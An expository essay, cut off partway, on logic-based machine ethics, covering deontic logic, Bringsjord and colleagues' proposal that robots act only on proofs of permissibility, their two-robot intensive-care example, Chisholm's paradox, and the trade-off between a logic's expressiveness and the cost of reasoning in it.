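# Expressiveness and efficiency in logic-based machine ethics

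## Robots that must prove an action permissible

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build norms into machines. In its logic-based branch, designers express each norm as a formula in a formal language, stating what a robot must, may or must not do. They add formulas describing the robot's surroundings and use a program to derive what follows for the action at hand. The language comes from deontic logic, a family of logics with operators for "obligatory" (O), "permitted" (P) and "forbidden" (F), which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned into an academic discipline with a 1951 paper. A robot's ethical code is the finite set of formulas stating the norms it is to follow.

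A robot that must prove an action permissible needs a logical language expressive enough to state the norms people care about, which mention particular persons, promises, deadlines and what to do after someone has violated a norm. It also needs a program that answers before the time to act has passed. These needs conflict because the more a language can express, the more work it generally takes to determine what follows from a set of its sentences. For sufficiently expressive languages, no program can determine this in every case.

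### The proposal of 2006

A plain statement of the logic-based programme comes from Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. The three worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, and they wanted to know how anyone could be sure in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would keep to the norms its human overseers had chosen. Their answer was to let robots perform only those actions for which there is a proof of permissibility, in a deontic logic that humans have selected. They put the goal as two conditions:

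1. A robot takes only permissible actions.
2. A robot performs every relevant action that is obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts among the actions available.

For the first condition, Bringsjord and colleagues require an inspectable proof that every meaningful action is at least permissible, not just that it be so in fact. If the ethical code does not cover an action, their 2006 proposal therefore blocks it, whereas a filter that blocks only actions it can prove forbidden would allow it.

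The method starts from an ethical code in English, like those in ethics textbooks. It is neutral between ethical theories and allows mixtures, such as a utilitarian rule for the dosage of painkillers next to a duty-based rule on mercy killing. Someone then translates the code into formulas of a chosen logic. The designers add general truths about the world (for example, that "later than" is a transitive relation) and particular truths about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. Together, these three sets form the theory from which the machine proves things. The programmers implement the logic's proof calculus, which consists of its axioms and rules of inference, and give the overseers an interactive system for querying theorem provers and model finders. The method requires natural deduction, in which proofs proceed by making suppositions and discharging them, because almost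 nobody can read the proofs produced by resolution, the technique behind a number of automated provers.

Bringsjord and colleagues favor logic partly because moral philosophers already argue in declarative sentences and because logic has worked well in computer science. Their stronger reason is that proof gives better grounds for trust than testing. A robot can pass every trial and still fail the next one, whereas the conclusion of a deductive proof must be true if the premises are. Trust then depends on whether the formulas capture the code that the overseers meant and whether the description of the ward is correct. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the approach is powerless where humans cannot formulate a code, and they advise against deploying robots in life-or-death situations for which nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

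### Standard deontic logic

The simplest logic in which to try this out is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds to ordinary propositional logic one operator, O, read as "it is obligatory that" or "it ought to be that". The other two operators are abbreviations: Pp stands for ¬O¬p (p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory), and Fp stands for O¬p. In the version of McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of the field, SDL contains all propositional tautologies and two axioms,

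- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → Pp

and two rules. Modus ponens leads from p and p → q to q. Necessitation leads from p to Op, but only when p is itself a theorem. It does not license the step from "the window is broken" to "the window ought to be broken".

Suppose the code for a robot on a night ward contains two formulas, Om and O(m → r), where m stands for "the patient gets her pain medication tonight" and r for "the chart records a dose tonight". Axiom K gives O(m → r) → (Om → Or), and two applications of modus ponens then yield Or, which proves that the record is obligatory too. Since D gives Pr from Or, the robot can also prove that making the record is permissible.

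The semantics of SDL explains why such steps are safe. A model specifies a set of possible worlds, which worlds are ideal alternatives to which, and which simple sentences are true at each world. A world's ideal alternatives are worlds where things go as they should by that world's norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke-Style Semantics for SDL* defines Op as true at a world exactly when p is true at all of that world's ideal alternatives, and Pp as true when p is true at one or more of them. Every world must have at least one ideal alternative. This requirement corresponds to axiom D and excludes conflicts of duty, since p and ¬p cannot both hold in the same alternative.

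For the ward, let w be the actual world, where nobody has brought the medication and the chart is blank. Its ideal alternatives are u and v, each of which is also its own ideal alternative. In both, the patient gets the medication and the chart records it, but the corridor lamp is on in u and off in v. At w, Om and Or are true although m and r are false. People can break norms, so SDL has no axiom leading from Op to p. The lamp is optional in this model because it is on in one ideal alternative and off in the other. In another model of the same two-formula code, the lamp is off in every ideal alternative, so having it on is forbidden. Neither "the lamp may be on" nor "the lamp must not be on" therefore follows from the code, and a robot that needs a proof of permissibility does not touch the switch. If the designers want the robot to do anything beyond its duties, they have to write permissions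 into the code, one by one or by general rule.

SDL can produce a contradiction once somebody has failed in a duty. A third norm for the ward's code, against false entries, might be that if the patient does not get her medication, the chart ought not to record a dose (¬m → O¬r). If she does not get it (¬m), modus ponens gives O¬r, which by axiom D contradicts the Or derived earlier. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues retell it with a surgeon who fails to operate. They count it among the open problems of their proposal, because robots will work alongside humans who neglect their duties, and the two conditions do not cover situations in which something has already gone wrong. In classical logic, every formula follows from a contradiction, so after one missed dose a robot that acts on proofs could prove any action permissible.

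### Two robots in intensive care

SDL also lacks agents. Om doesn't specify who must bring the medication, and a hospital with two robots needs to settle which robot has which duty. For their worked case, Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty, in a version that Yuko Murakami axiomatised. It is a stit ("sees to it that") logic, and its two central operators are [i]p, "agent i sees to it that p", and Oᵢp, "agent i ought to see to it that p". (The 2006 paper uses other symbols for them.) Horty's original semantics assigns each possible world a number for its value. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, summarises an agent's duty in this semantics as the action at the best, or dominant, choice.

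*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses an equivalent semantics without the numbers. The worlds of a model are the ways a single moment could turn out. Each agent's options divide these worlds into cells, one per option, and whichever options the agents choose, their cells have at least one world in common. [i]p is true at a world when p holds throughout the cell i has chosen there, and Oᵢp is true when p holds in all the worlds that are best with respect to i's duties.

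The authors set their case in the year 2020, then fourteen years off. Two robots, R1 and R2, work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and whom the staff expect to wean from it as her strength returns. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very costly. There are two actions to consider, both unsavoury:

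- *term*: ending H1's life support without human authorisation, in order to secure organs for five people on waiting lists who will soon die without them;
- *delay*: holding back H2's pain medication in order to save money for a hospital that is short of it.

Four ethical codes are candidates. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and O is a code for R2 that matches common sense. J\* extends J to R2, and O\* extends O to R1. The code O is unrelated to the operator O. The theory represents each code as a conditional stating that if the code is in force, its duties hold.

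| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | O₁ term | none |
| O | none | O₂ ¬delay |
| J\* | O₁ term | O₂ delay |
| O\* | O₁ ¬term | O₂ ¬delay |

The 2006 paper's English gloss of J\* assigns the delay to R1, but the formula and the story both assign it to R2.

The paper then grades the outcomes with plus and minus signs, adding exclamation marks for emphasis, because numbers might suggest that the evaluation has to be utilitarian.

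| | R2 gives the medication | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

One more premise is needed to connect what the robots ought to do with what they do. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations, meaning that if i ought to see to it that i ought to see to it that p, then i sees to it that p (in symbols, OᵢOᵢp → [i]p).

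The authors then ask whether the best outcome, +!!, follows from each code. It follows from O\* but not from J, O or J\*. The proof takes four steps. If O\* is in force, then so is O, and R1 ought to see to it that life support stays on. O also implies that R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not delayed. By the premise about stringent obligations, both robots do what they ought, which gives [1]¬term and [2]¬delay. Together these meet the condition for +!! in the table of outcomes. Murakami reports the same results for all four codes in her summary of the case.

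The negative answers differ. Under J\*, both robots do the bad thing and the outcome is the worst of the four. Under O, R2 delivers the medication, but the code does not settle what R1 does, so there is a model in which R1 ends life support and another in which it does not. Bringsjord and colleagues write that the best result is obtainable only if O\* is operative, but the four answers support the weaker claim that only O\* guarantees it.

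The paper explains the premise about stringent obligations in terms of an obligation to be obligated, which it treats as more demanding than a simple obligation, and compares the formula to a known theorem of ordinary modal logic. In Lyon and van Berkel's semantics, however, stringent and simple obligations are equivalent. The truth of Oᵢp depends only on which worlds are best for i, and these are the same at every world in the moment. If Oᵢp is true at one of these worlds, it is therefore true at all of them, including the best ones, so OᵢOᵢp is true as well. The premise then amounts to assuming that the robots do everything they ought to do. This is not a theorem of the logic, which can consistently describe Lyon and van Berkel's example of Jade, a cyclist in London who ought to ride on the left, could do so, and rides on the right. The hospital proof therefore establishes that obedience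 to O\* leads to the best outcome, but it assumes that the robots obey.

The case also concerns a different task from the one in the two conditions. Before the robots go on duty, overseers run a query against each of four codes and pick the code that yields the best outcome, a process the authors call meta-reasoning. A robot on the ward has to prove, from a code already chosen, that its next action is permissible. If the automated methods fail to give a verdict, the authors have the robot suspend its behaviour and consult humans, who then work out with the interactive system whether the action is permissible, forbidden or obligatory.

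Suspension is a safe default only where waiting does no harm. If R2's prover has not yet determined whether to give H2 her dose, R2 does nothing while the overseers begin to investigate, and the medication comes late, which O\* was chosen to prevent. Provided that inaction counts as permissible, suspension ensures that a robot takes only permissible actions, but it does not ensure that the robot performs its obligatory ones.

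The authors say that they built and demonstrated an implementation in 2005, and that a reader can check the reasoning with any standard theorem prover for first-order logic (logic with "for all" and "there is" ranging over individuals) by encoding the deontic operators as functions. Lyon and van Berkel call the 2005 work an important first step. It encoded a natural deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, a proof environment, which made it possible to verify proofs formally, but they point out that it did not specify a proof search guaranteed to terminate. A robot that meets a new situation without a human at its side needs to find a proof (proof search), which is a different task from verifying an existing one (proof checking).

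### Terms from logic and computation

Stating exactly how hard that search is requires a few concepts. The night ward example can illustrate most of them.

A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model, and satisfiable when it is true at some world of some model. Om → Pm is valid in SDL. Om is satisfiable but not valid, because in some models the medication is not obligatory. Om ∧ O¬m is not satisfiable. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a program that can test for one property can also test for the other. Checking whether something follows from a code means checking whether a formula is valid. For example, Or follows from Om and O(m → r) because (Om ∧ O(m → r)) → Or is valid.

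A proof procedure is sound if it proves only what follows, and complete if it proves everything that follows. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never proves anything is sound and one that calls every formula a theorem is complete. SDL's axioms and rules are both sound and complete with respect to the models described above. For a robot, the two properties bear on different conditions of the 2006 proposal. An unsound prover may prove a forbidden act permissible. An incomplete one may miss the proof that a patient is owed her medication, in which case the robot does nothing, without detecting any violation of its rules.

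A question is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right yes or no. The validity of a propositional formula is decidable, since one can write out its truth table. Murakami proved that her version of Horty's logic is also decidable by showing that each consistent formula has a finite model. A question is semidecidable if some procedure halts with yes on every true case but may run forever on the others. For example, one can confirm that a computer program halts by running it until it does, but a program that is still running may or may not halt later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm settles this question for all programs. Validity in first-order logic is also semidecidable but not decidable. A machine can list all possible proofs and stop when it finds one for the formula, but if it hasn't found one yet, the formula may still be valid.

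Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to answer a decidable question grows, in the worst case, with the length of the input. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke 2023) applies this measure to moral problems and follows the usual convention that a problem is tractable when the number of machine steps stays below some fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any such bound. For example, a truth table for 30 sentence letters has about a billion rows, which a machine checking a billion rows a second finishes in about a second. The same machine needs 13 days for 50 letters and about 37 years for 60.

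Six classes of yes-or-no questions come up often with deontic logics. In the table, a certificate is evidence for an answer, such as a row of a truth table in which a formula is true.

| Class | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | Is this SDL formula true at this world of this finite model? |
| NP | a yes has a short certificate that a machine can check in polynomial time | Is this propositional formula satisfiable? |
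| coNP | a no has such a certificate | Is this propositional formula valid? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, with no separate limit on time | Is "for every p there is a q such that p ↔ q" true, where p and q range over truth values? |
| EXPTIME | exponential time | Can the player to move force a win in chess on an n × n board? |
| NEXPTIME | a yes has a certificate of at most exponential length that a machine can check in exponential time | Is this formula of multi-agent stit logic satisfiable? |

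P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, and EXPTIME inside NEXPTIME. Researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that NP is larger than P, meaning that finding a solution can be harder than checking one. They have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be reduced to it by a polynomial-time translation, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a proof procedure. Lyon and van Berkel cite two results showing that a small addition to a stit logic without duties can sharply increase its complexity. Deciding the logic is NP-complete for a single agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several agents.

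All these notions apply to families of questions rather than to individual questions. If a logic is undecidable, no single procedure decides every formula in it, but many particular formulas may still be easy to decide. Similarly, a worst-case bound does not show how often the worst case occurs on a hospital ward.

### Consequence, truth in a model, and the behaviour of a program

People who ask whether a robot's ethics is "correct" may mean different things, and the results on decidability and efficiency apply differently to each.

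The query in the hospital case is whether a statement follows from the code, meaning that it holds in every model of the formulas, including situations nobody has thought of. A positive answer comes with a proof, and a negative one ideally comes with a countermodel, a situation in which the code holds but the statement fails, like the one in which R1 ends life support under code O. The complexity classes for the stit logics apply to this question, as does undecidability where it occurs.

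Model checking determines whether a statement is true in one given model, where the possible worlds, options and duties are already specified. For a finite model, this usually takes far less computation than searching for a proof. To evaluate the formula Or at the world w of the ward, a program visits u and v and reads off r. Lyon and van Berkel distinguish their own work from an earlier model-checking algorithm by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas for a relative of Horty's logic. The earlier algorithm takes a model and an obligation and determines whether the obligation holds in that model, while Lyon and van Berkel's procedure takes an arbitrary formula and returns either a proof or a countermodel. Model checking cannot correct for omissions in the model, such as the possibility that the pump is empty.

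The proof that O\* yields the best outcome does not show that the robot's software always behaves well. R1's controller has to recognise the patient, classify what its arm is about to do as *term* or as something harmless, start the prover, and obey the result. The proof is about formulas and covers none of these steps. If a sound prover receives the false premise "this syringe contains the prescribed dose", its derivation will be correct, but the robot can still kill the patient. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what arbitrary programs will do, though engineers do prove properties of particular programs that they have written with proof in mind. Bringsjord and colleagues partly recognise this problem, since they ask for a formal semantics for the programming language of their interactive system so that overseers can verify the code written in it. Their hospital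 case, however, addresses only what follows from the robot's ethical code.

### The authors' own doubt

"Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots" lists speed among the challenges its method faces. It describes a "legendarily strong tension between expressiveness and efficiency", citing Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman's 1985 work, and accepts that conditions will never be ideal. The ethical codes it envisages will probably need logics that mix several kinds of modality, translated into first-order logic so that existing provers can work on them. The paper acknowledges that checking whether a formula is a theorem of such a logic will be slow, even one case at a time. It gives two reasons for hope: codes are small by the standards of automated reasoning, and provers keep getting faster.

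The hospital case does little to test that hope. Its language names two robots, two actions and four codes, but it cannot express statements about all robots or about any patient who may arrive. The authors say in a footnote that they kept it simple for a broad readership, and that Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, already requires a more expressive logic than the one they used.

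## What an ethical code needs its logic to say

Each sentence of a logical language divides the possible situations into those where it is true and those where it is false. One language is at least as expressive as another if it can draw every division the other can, and more expressive if it can also draw one the other cannot. The quickest way to prove that one language cannot draw all of another's divisions is to find two situations that some sentence of the other language distinguishes but no sentence of the first does. Suppose the same plain facts hold on two wards, but the norms require pain medication on one and leave it optional on the other. No formula of propositional logic distinguishes these wards, but the SDL formula Om is true only on the first.

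One language can be less expressive than another even when it distinguishes all the same situations. A language with sentence letters and "and", but neither "or" nor "not", can distinguish any two situations that propositional logic can, because they must differ in the truth value of some letter. Yet it has no sentence that is true exactly when p or q is true, so it cannot express that at least one of two things is the case without specifying which.

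### Incomplete knowledge and the cost of inference

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, traced much of the cost of inference to such partial information. They studied knowledge bases, stores of sentences that a program treats as true, and asked how hard it is to determine whether a further sentence follows. Mathematicians use first-order logic to describe infinite collections, but most knowledge bases describe finite ones. There, Levesque and Brachman argue, the logic's expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Three of their examples are:

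- ¬Student(john): John is not a student, which leaves open what he is.
- Parent(sue, bill) ∨ Parent(sue, george): Bill or George is a parent of Sue, which leaves open which of them it is.
- ∃x(Cousin(bill, x) ∧ Male(x)): Bill has a male cousin, which leaves open who he is.

A database leaves nothing of this kind open. Suppose one lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373, the list is complete, and different codes stand for different courses. A program can then find the number of courses by counting. Suppose instead that the list may be incomplete, but that at least one of csc148 and csc149 is also a computer science course, and that csc373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. If there are no other candidates, there must be three courses, but the program has to rule out csc149 to determine this. As Brachman and Levesque (2005) point out in lecture slides, each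 further two-way disjunction can double the number of cases, so the total can grow as fast as the number of rows in a truth table.

A small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Levesque and Brachman compare two languages for describing types of things, such as "person whose every friend is a doctor". The task is to determine whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. For the smaller language, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input length. The larger language has one more operator, which narrows a relation to a type, so that "friend" can become "male friend". This makes the task coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as testing whether a propositional formula is valid. Neither language contains "or" or "not", but "every male friend is a doctor" amounts to "every friend is either not male or a doctor", so the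 program has to reason by cases again.

Levesque and Brachman thought the worst case mattered more for robots than for mathematicians. Someone who gives a prover an open problem can wait for months and then redirect it. A robot that must determine whether it is raining before it can act may get stuck on a minor but logically difficult subgoal. Stopping the prover after a fixed time guarantees an answer, but makes it very hard to specify what that answer will be. They called this a "pseudo-solution". They used the same word for restricting the language, but saw one advantage in doing so, which is that the program still computes exactly what its sentences imply.

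### The objection that restricted languages are useless

In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, Doyle and Patil (1991) attack what they call the restricted language thesis, which they attribute to Levesque and Brachman. The thesis holds that general-purpose systems should omit every construct that could push the worst-case response time beyond a polynomial bound. Doyle and Patil had worked with NIKL, a language restricted in this way, and they list ordinary concepts that it cannot define. It has no "or", so it cannot define a legally employable person as someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant. It has no "not", so it cannot define an unemployed person. It also excludes definitions that refer to themselves, such as defining a person as at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk.

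If a language is too restricted to define a concept, developers have to enter it as an undefined term, which the program cannot classify. When researchers rewrote ABEL, a program for diagnosing acid-base and electrolyte disorders, in NIKL, NIKL could classify fewer than a third of ABEL's concepts. NIKL's restrictions were only partly responsible, because many medical concepts have no exact definition in any language. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, had shared software for generating English, but their NIKL versions were incompatible because the translators had invented different workarounds.

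Doyle and Patil would limit troublesome constructs instead of banning them. People understand sentences with clauses nested up to three or four levels deep, and a formal language could similarly allow a few short disjunctions. Doyle and Patil would also let a reasoner interrupt a query that takes too long.

Levesque and Brachman already reply to some of this in the 1985 paper. They deny that any single language is best, and they accept that a system which acquires its knowledge piecemeal may need all of first-order logic. They also describe KRYPTON, a system that pairs a first-order theorem prover with a faster specialist for definitions. They refuse to rely on average speed because, they argue, nobody can characterise an average case. Doyle and Patil answer that developers can estimate it from experience, and they cite NIKL's classifier, which takes exponential time in the worst case but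 responds quickly in practice.

Bernhard Nebel of the Technical University of Berlin proved that complete inference is intractable even for two of the restricted languages, BACK and KANDOR. Researchers had conjectured that KANDOR's inferences were both complete and tractable. Designers can therefore give up useful constructs without gaining guaranteed speed.

Doyle and Patil concede that worst-case limits may be reasonable for exceptionally critical applications, where a late answer has horrible consequences, but they regard these as rare. Robots in intensive care are one such application. Their designers can use a restricted language only if it can express the norms the robots must follow.

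### Individuals, agents and conditions

"Every patient in severe pain ought to receive relief" is a norm about individuals. SDL has no quantifiers, so a designer can write one formula for each patient now on the ward but none for patients who arrive later. Quantifiers also separate two readings of "a nurse ought to stay on the ward". It can mean that it ought to be that some nurse or other stays (O∃x Stay(x)), or that a particular nurse ought to stay (∃x O Stay(x)). If everyone leaves, a particular nurse has broken a norm only on the second reading.

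The sentence "R2 ought to see to it that H2 gets her medication" assigns a duty to an agent. Bringsjord and colleagues stress that it does not mean "it ought to be that R2 sees to it that H2 gets her medication", an older analysis they associate with Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. The difference matters when chance is involved. Suppose one drug will either cure the patient or kill her, and another is certain to bring partial relief. In the best possible outcome, R2 gives the first drug and the patient recovers, so it ought to be that R2 gives it. But R2 can't choose whether the drug cures her, so it doesn't follow that R2 ought to give it.

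Conditional duties are hard to express in SDL even without agents. Take "if the patient has a fever, the doctor ought to hear of it", with f for the fever and d for the doctor's hearing of it. In SDL, this can be written as f → Od or as O(f → d). The first is true whenever the patient has no fever, but so is f → O¬d, which imposes the opposite duty. The second follows just from the fact that the patient ought not to have a fever (O¬f), because the patient has no fever in any of the ideal alternatives. O(f → ¬d) follows for the same reason.

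### Chisholm's surgeon

These two renderings both appear in Chisholm's puzzle about duties that arise from a breach. Bringsjord and colleagues tell it with a surgeon called Jones, where s stands for "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to perform it":

1. Os: Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will.
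3. ¬s → O¬t: if he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he does not perform it.

This situation is possible, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has occurred in some hospital. In SDL, however, the four sentences lead to a contradiction by the same steps as the norm against false entries on the night ward. By axiom K, sentence 2 implies Os → Ot, which with sentence 1 gives Ot. Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, and axiom D rules out having both Ot and O¬t.

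Rewriting the conditionals does not solve the problem. If the second sentence becomes s → Ot, the contradiction disappears, but the sentence now follows from ¬s alone and no longer states a separate norm. If the third becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from Os, because Jones operates in every ideal alternative and "if he does not operate, he keeps silent" is therefore true in all of them. This also removes the contradiction, but Ot still follows, so Jones ought to promise the patient an operation that will not take place.

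The problem arises because O refers only to ideal alternatives, and Jones operates in all of them. SDL cannot describe what is best among the situations in which he does not. A common remedy is to rank the possible worlds from better to worse and use a two-place operator O(q | p), which is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. If Jones announces the surgery and performs it in the best worlds, and does neither in the next best, then O(t | s) and O(¬t | ¬s) are both true without contradiction. This adds expressive power as defined above, because two rankings can match on the facts and the ideal worlds but differ on whether a surgeon who is not going to operate should keep silent, and no SDL formula is true under one and false under the other.

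### Belief, time and exceptions

A code may require a robot to know something, as in "the night robot ought to know when a pump is leaking". Adding a knowledge operator to SDL is not enough to handle this. Whatever an agent knows is true, so "if the robot knows that the pump is leaking, the pump is leaking" is a theorem. Necessitation and axiom K then imply that if the robot ought to know that the pump is leaking, the pump ought to be leaking. A usable logic has to prevent this inference while keeping the useful ones.

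Time raises a similar problem. To represent "R2 ought to give the dose by midnight, or failing that as soon as possible", a designer can introduce one letter for a dose by midnight and another for a dose by one o'clock. But SDL doesn't connect the two letters, and it can't state when a duty begins or lapses. Adding dates doesn't solve Chisholm's puzzle either, because Jones has to decide before the surgery what to tell the patient.

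Most norms also have exceptions. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses an example from Plato's *Republic*, in which people ought to return what they borrow, but perhaps not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. In SDL, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. If "she lent me this" implies a duty to return it, then "she lent me this and has gone mad" implies the same duty, and adding a second norm against returning the weapon produces a contradiction. Designers can write the exceptions into the norm's condition, but then a robot must prove that none of them holds before it can derive the duty.

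Default rules avoid this burden. They permit a conclusion when a condition is provable and certain exceptions are not. Piazza and Sabatini illustrate this with the Jewish norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture), unless it is night. They attach to each step of a proof a record of what must and must not follow from the premises. Input/output logics similarly treat a conditional duty as a rule leading from a situation to what the norms require there, not as a sentence that is true or false.

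Piazza and Sabatini describe their system as computationally more efficient than either standard deontic logic or input/output logic. It works with propositional formulas, so it does not meet the need to represent individuals. Default reasoning does not, in general, make computation easier. Levesque and Brachman noted that on the best formal accounts of their time, reasoning with defaults is even harder than reasoning without them, because a program has to establish that something is not provable.

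### A formula for Asimov's First Law

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues give "the sort of formalization required" in a note to their 2006 paper. In the notation used here, it is

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Oₓ¬p)).

The variables x and y range over individuals, and p over states of affairs. The formula means that for any robot x, any human y and any state of affairs p that would injure y, x ought to see to it that p does not obtain.

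The third quantifier takes the formula beyond ordinary first-order logic. The variable p takes the place of an object's name in Injurious(p, y), but of a sentence in Oₓ¬p. The usual workaround, which Bringsjord and colleagues recommend for their own logics, is to encode sentences as terms so that an ordinary prover can handle them. Levesque and Brachman remarked that what expressiveness such encodings preserve was "still fairly mysterious".

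The formula Oₓ¬p also requires every robot to prevent every injury to every human, which is a very strong version of the clause about inaction. A duty merely not to injure anyone would be Oₓ¬[x]p, a duty of x not to bring p about. In Horty's logic, agents can do whatever they ought to do. If this principle carries over to the richer logic, a single injury that some robot cannot prevent makes the theory contradictory. Asimov's English also allows a milder reading, in which a robot must prevent only the harm it can prevent, but a designer would have to add that condition to the formula.

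The hospital case needed none of these quantifiers, and Murakami's decidable logic sufficed for it. One could also apply the First Law to that ward without quantifiers, by writing out the formula's eight instances for two robots, two patients and two states of affairs (*term* and *delay*). This works only while the list of robots, patients and states of affairs is complete, so it does not cover a new patient. States of affairs are even more numerous, since any two combine into another.

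Bringsjord and colleagues estimate that the code, the general truths and the description of the workplace would together contain no more than four million formulas, and they cite work suggesting that provers can handle sets of that size quickly enough. Their estimate concerns only the number of formulas. The First Law is a single formula, but its form makes it hard to reason with.

### Deontological tests in modal logic

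Formalizing principles from moral philosophy takes logical resources similar to those needed for Asimov's fictional law. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim formulate three principles in quantified modal logic. They start from action plans of the form C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a takes the reasons C as sufficient for doing A. For example, a shopper would like a new watch, sees that he can get away with stealing one, and takes these facts as sufficient reason to steal it.

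Their first principle, generalization, descends from Kant. An agent must be able to believe rationally that his reasons would still apply if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. If ◇S means that the agent can rationally believe S, and Poss(S) means that S is physically possible, an action plan is generalizable only if

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

The theft fails this test. If everyone who could get away with stealing a watch stole one, shops would lock up their watches, and the shopper could no longer get away with it.

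The test applies to the agent's real reasons, which may be more general than the ones he states. An ambulance driver might turn on the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. He might point out that this rarely happens, so the siren would still work if every driver did the same. But if he would also use it to pick up his children on time, his plan is to use it whenever punctuality is important to him, and that plan is not generalizable.

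The second principle, joint autonomy, forbids plans that an agent is rationally constrained to believe will interfere with the ethical plans of others. Pulling someone back from the kerb violates this principle if the street is empty and she planned to cross it, but not if she planned to cross only when no car was coming and has overlooked one. In the second case, the rescuer's reason for acting (a car is coming) is incompatible with her reasons for crossing. The third principle requires an action to produce at least as much expected utility as any available alternative that satisfies the other two. Hooker and Kim note that this principle takes them into second-order logic, because it quantifies over actions, which the notation represents as predicates.

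Hooker and Kim apply these principles to a machine that reminds a patient to take medication. When the patient refuses, the machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. In their modified version of the case, the patient loses certain privileges if the machine does so. They conclude that the machine should notify the supervisor if the patient has given informed consent to notification and has not taken the medication at the prescribed time. This rule respects autonomy because a patient who knows of it can rationally plan to use those privileges only if he takes his medication or has not consented, and the rule does not apply in either case.

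### Which notions the robot itself needs

The rule that Hooker and Kim would put into the machine contains no modal operator and no quantifier over actions. The human programmer applies the principles, checking each rule before giving it to the machine. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make this division explicit in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They use logical notation for precision but do not define a deductive system or a formal semantics. From each rule they derive test propositions, which must be true if the rule is to be ethical but "need not appear in the AI rule base". People or machine-learning systems then judge these propositions from evidence, for instance by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

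So a robot's run-time logic need not contain a notion just because ethics uses it. Levesque and Brachman illustrate this with two short programs that print the same colours for the same things, though one stores facts about colours and the other has a separate print instruction for each item. Likewise, once designers have worked out what Jones should tell his patient in each case, a robot in his position needs only the instruction to keep silent if the surgery is off.

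This does not automatically satisfy the 2006 proposal, which asks for a proof that each meaningful action is permissible, but the proof could come in two parts. The designers would use a more expressive logic to prove that an action is permissible whenever certain conditions hold. The robot would then prove, in a less expressive logic, that those conditions hold now. For the First Law, the designers could write rules with a variable for "any patient on the ward", which the robot fills in with each new patient's name.

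The division fails when the robot's own information is incomplete in a way that the rules did not anticipate. Suppose R2 can establish only that one of two visitors disconnected a drip, or that somebody gave the patient a drug that is not on the chart. To work out what it may do next, R2 has to reason with "or" and "someone", the constructs that Levesque and Brachman identified as computationally demanding. The constructs that the run-time logic needs therefore depend on which facts the robot may have to leave open and which questions its designers can settle beforehand. Engesser and Ciabattoni restrict the robot's logic, whereas the deontic cognitive event calculus keeps quantifiers, belief and time.

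Judgements made beforehand can also become outdated. Kim and colleagues observe that drivers in some parts of the world expect others to enter a main road without waiting for a gap, and make allowances for it. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre is dangerous. A rule may therefore pass the utility test in one city and fail it in another, and a car that contains only the rule cannot detect the difference.

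## Why quantifiers make deontic logic undecidable

Quantifiers let a code cover patients who have not yet arrived, but they also make it impossible to work out in every case what follows from it. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. Deontic logics with the same quantifiers have the same limit, and their deontic operators make it harder to avoid than in first-order logic alone.

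### A formula that describes a machine's run

The proof shows that a procedure for validity would also solve the halting problem. A Turing machine works on a tape divided into cells, each of which holds one symbol. At every moment the machine is in one of finitely many states and its head scans one cell. Its program is a finite list of instructions. For example, if the machine is in state 1 and scans a blank cell, it might write a stroke there, move its head one cell to the right and go into state 2. Suppose a machine M starts on the first cell of a blank tape that has no last cell, and its head never tries to move left from the first cell.

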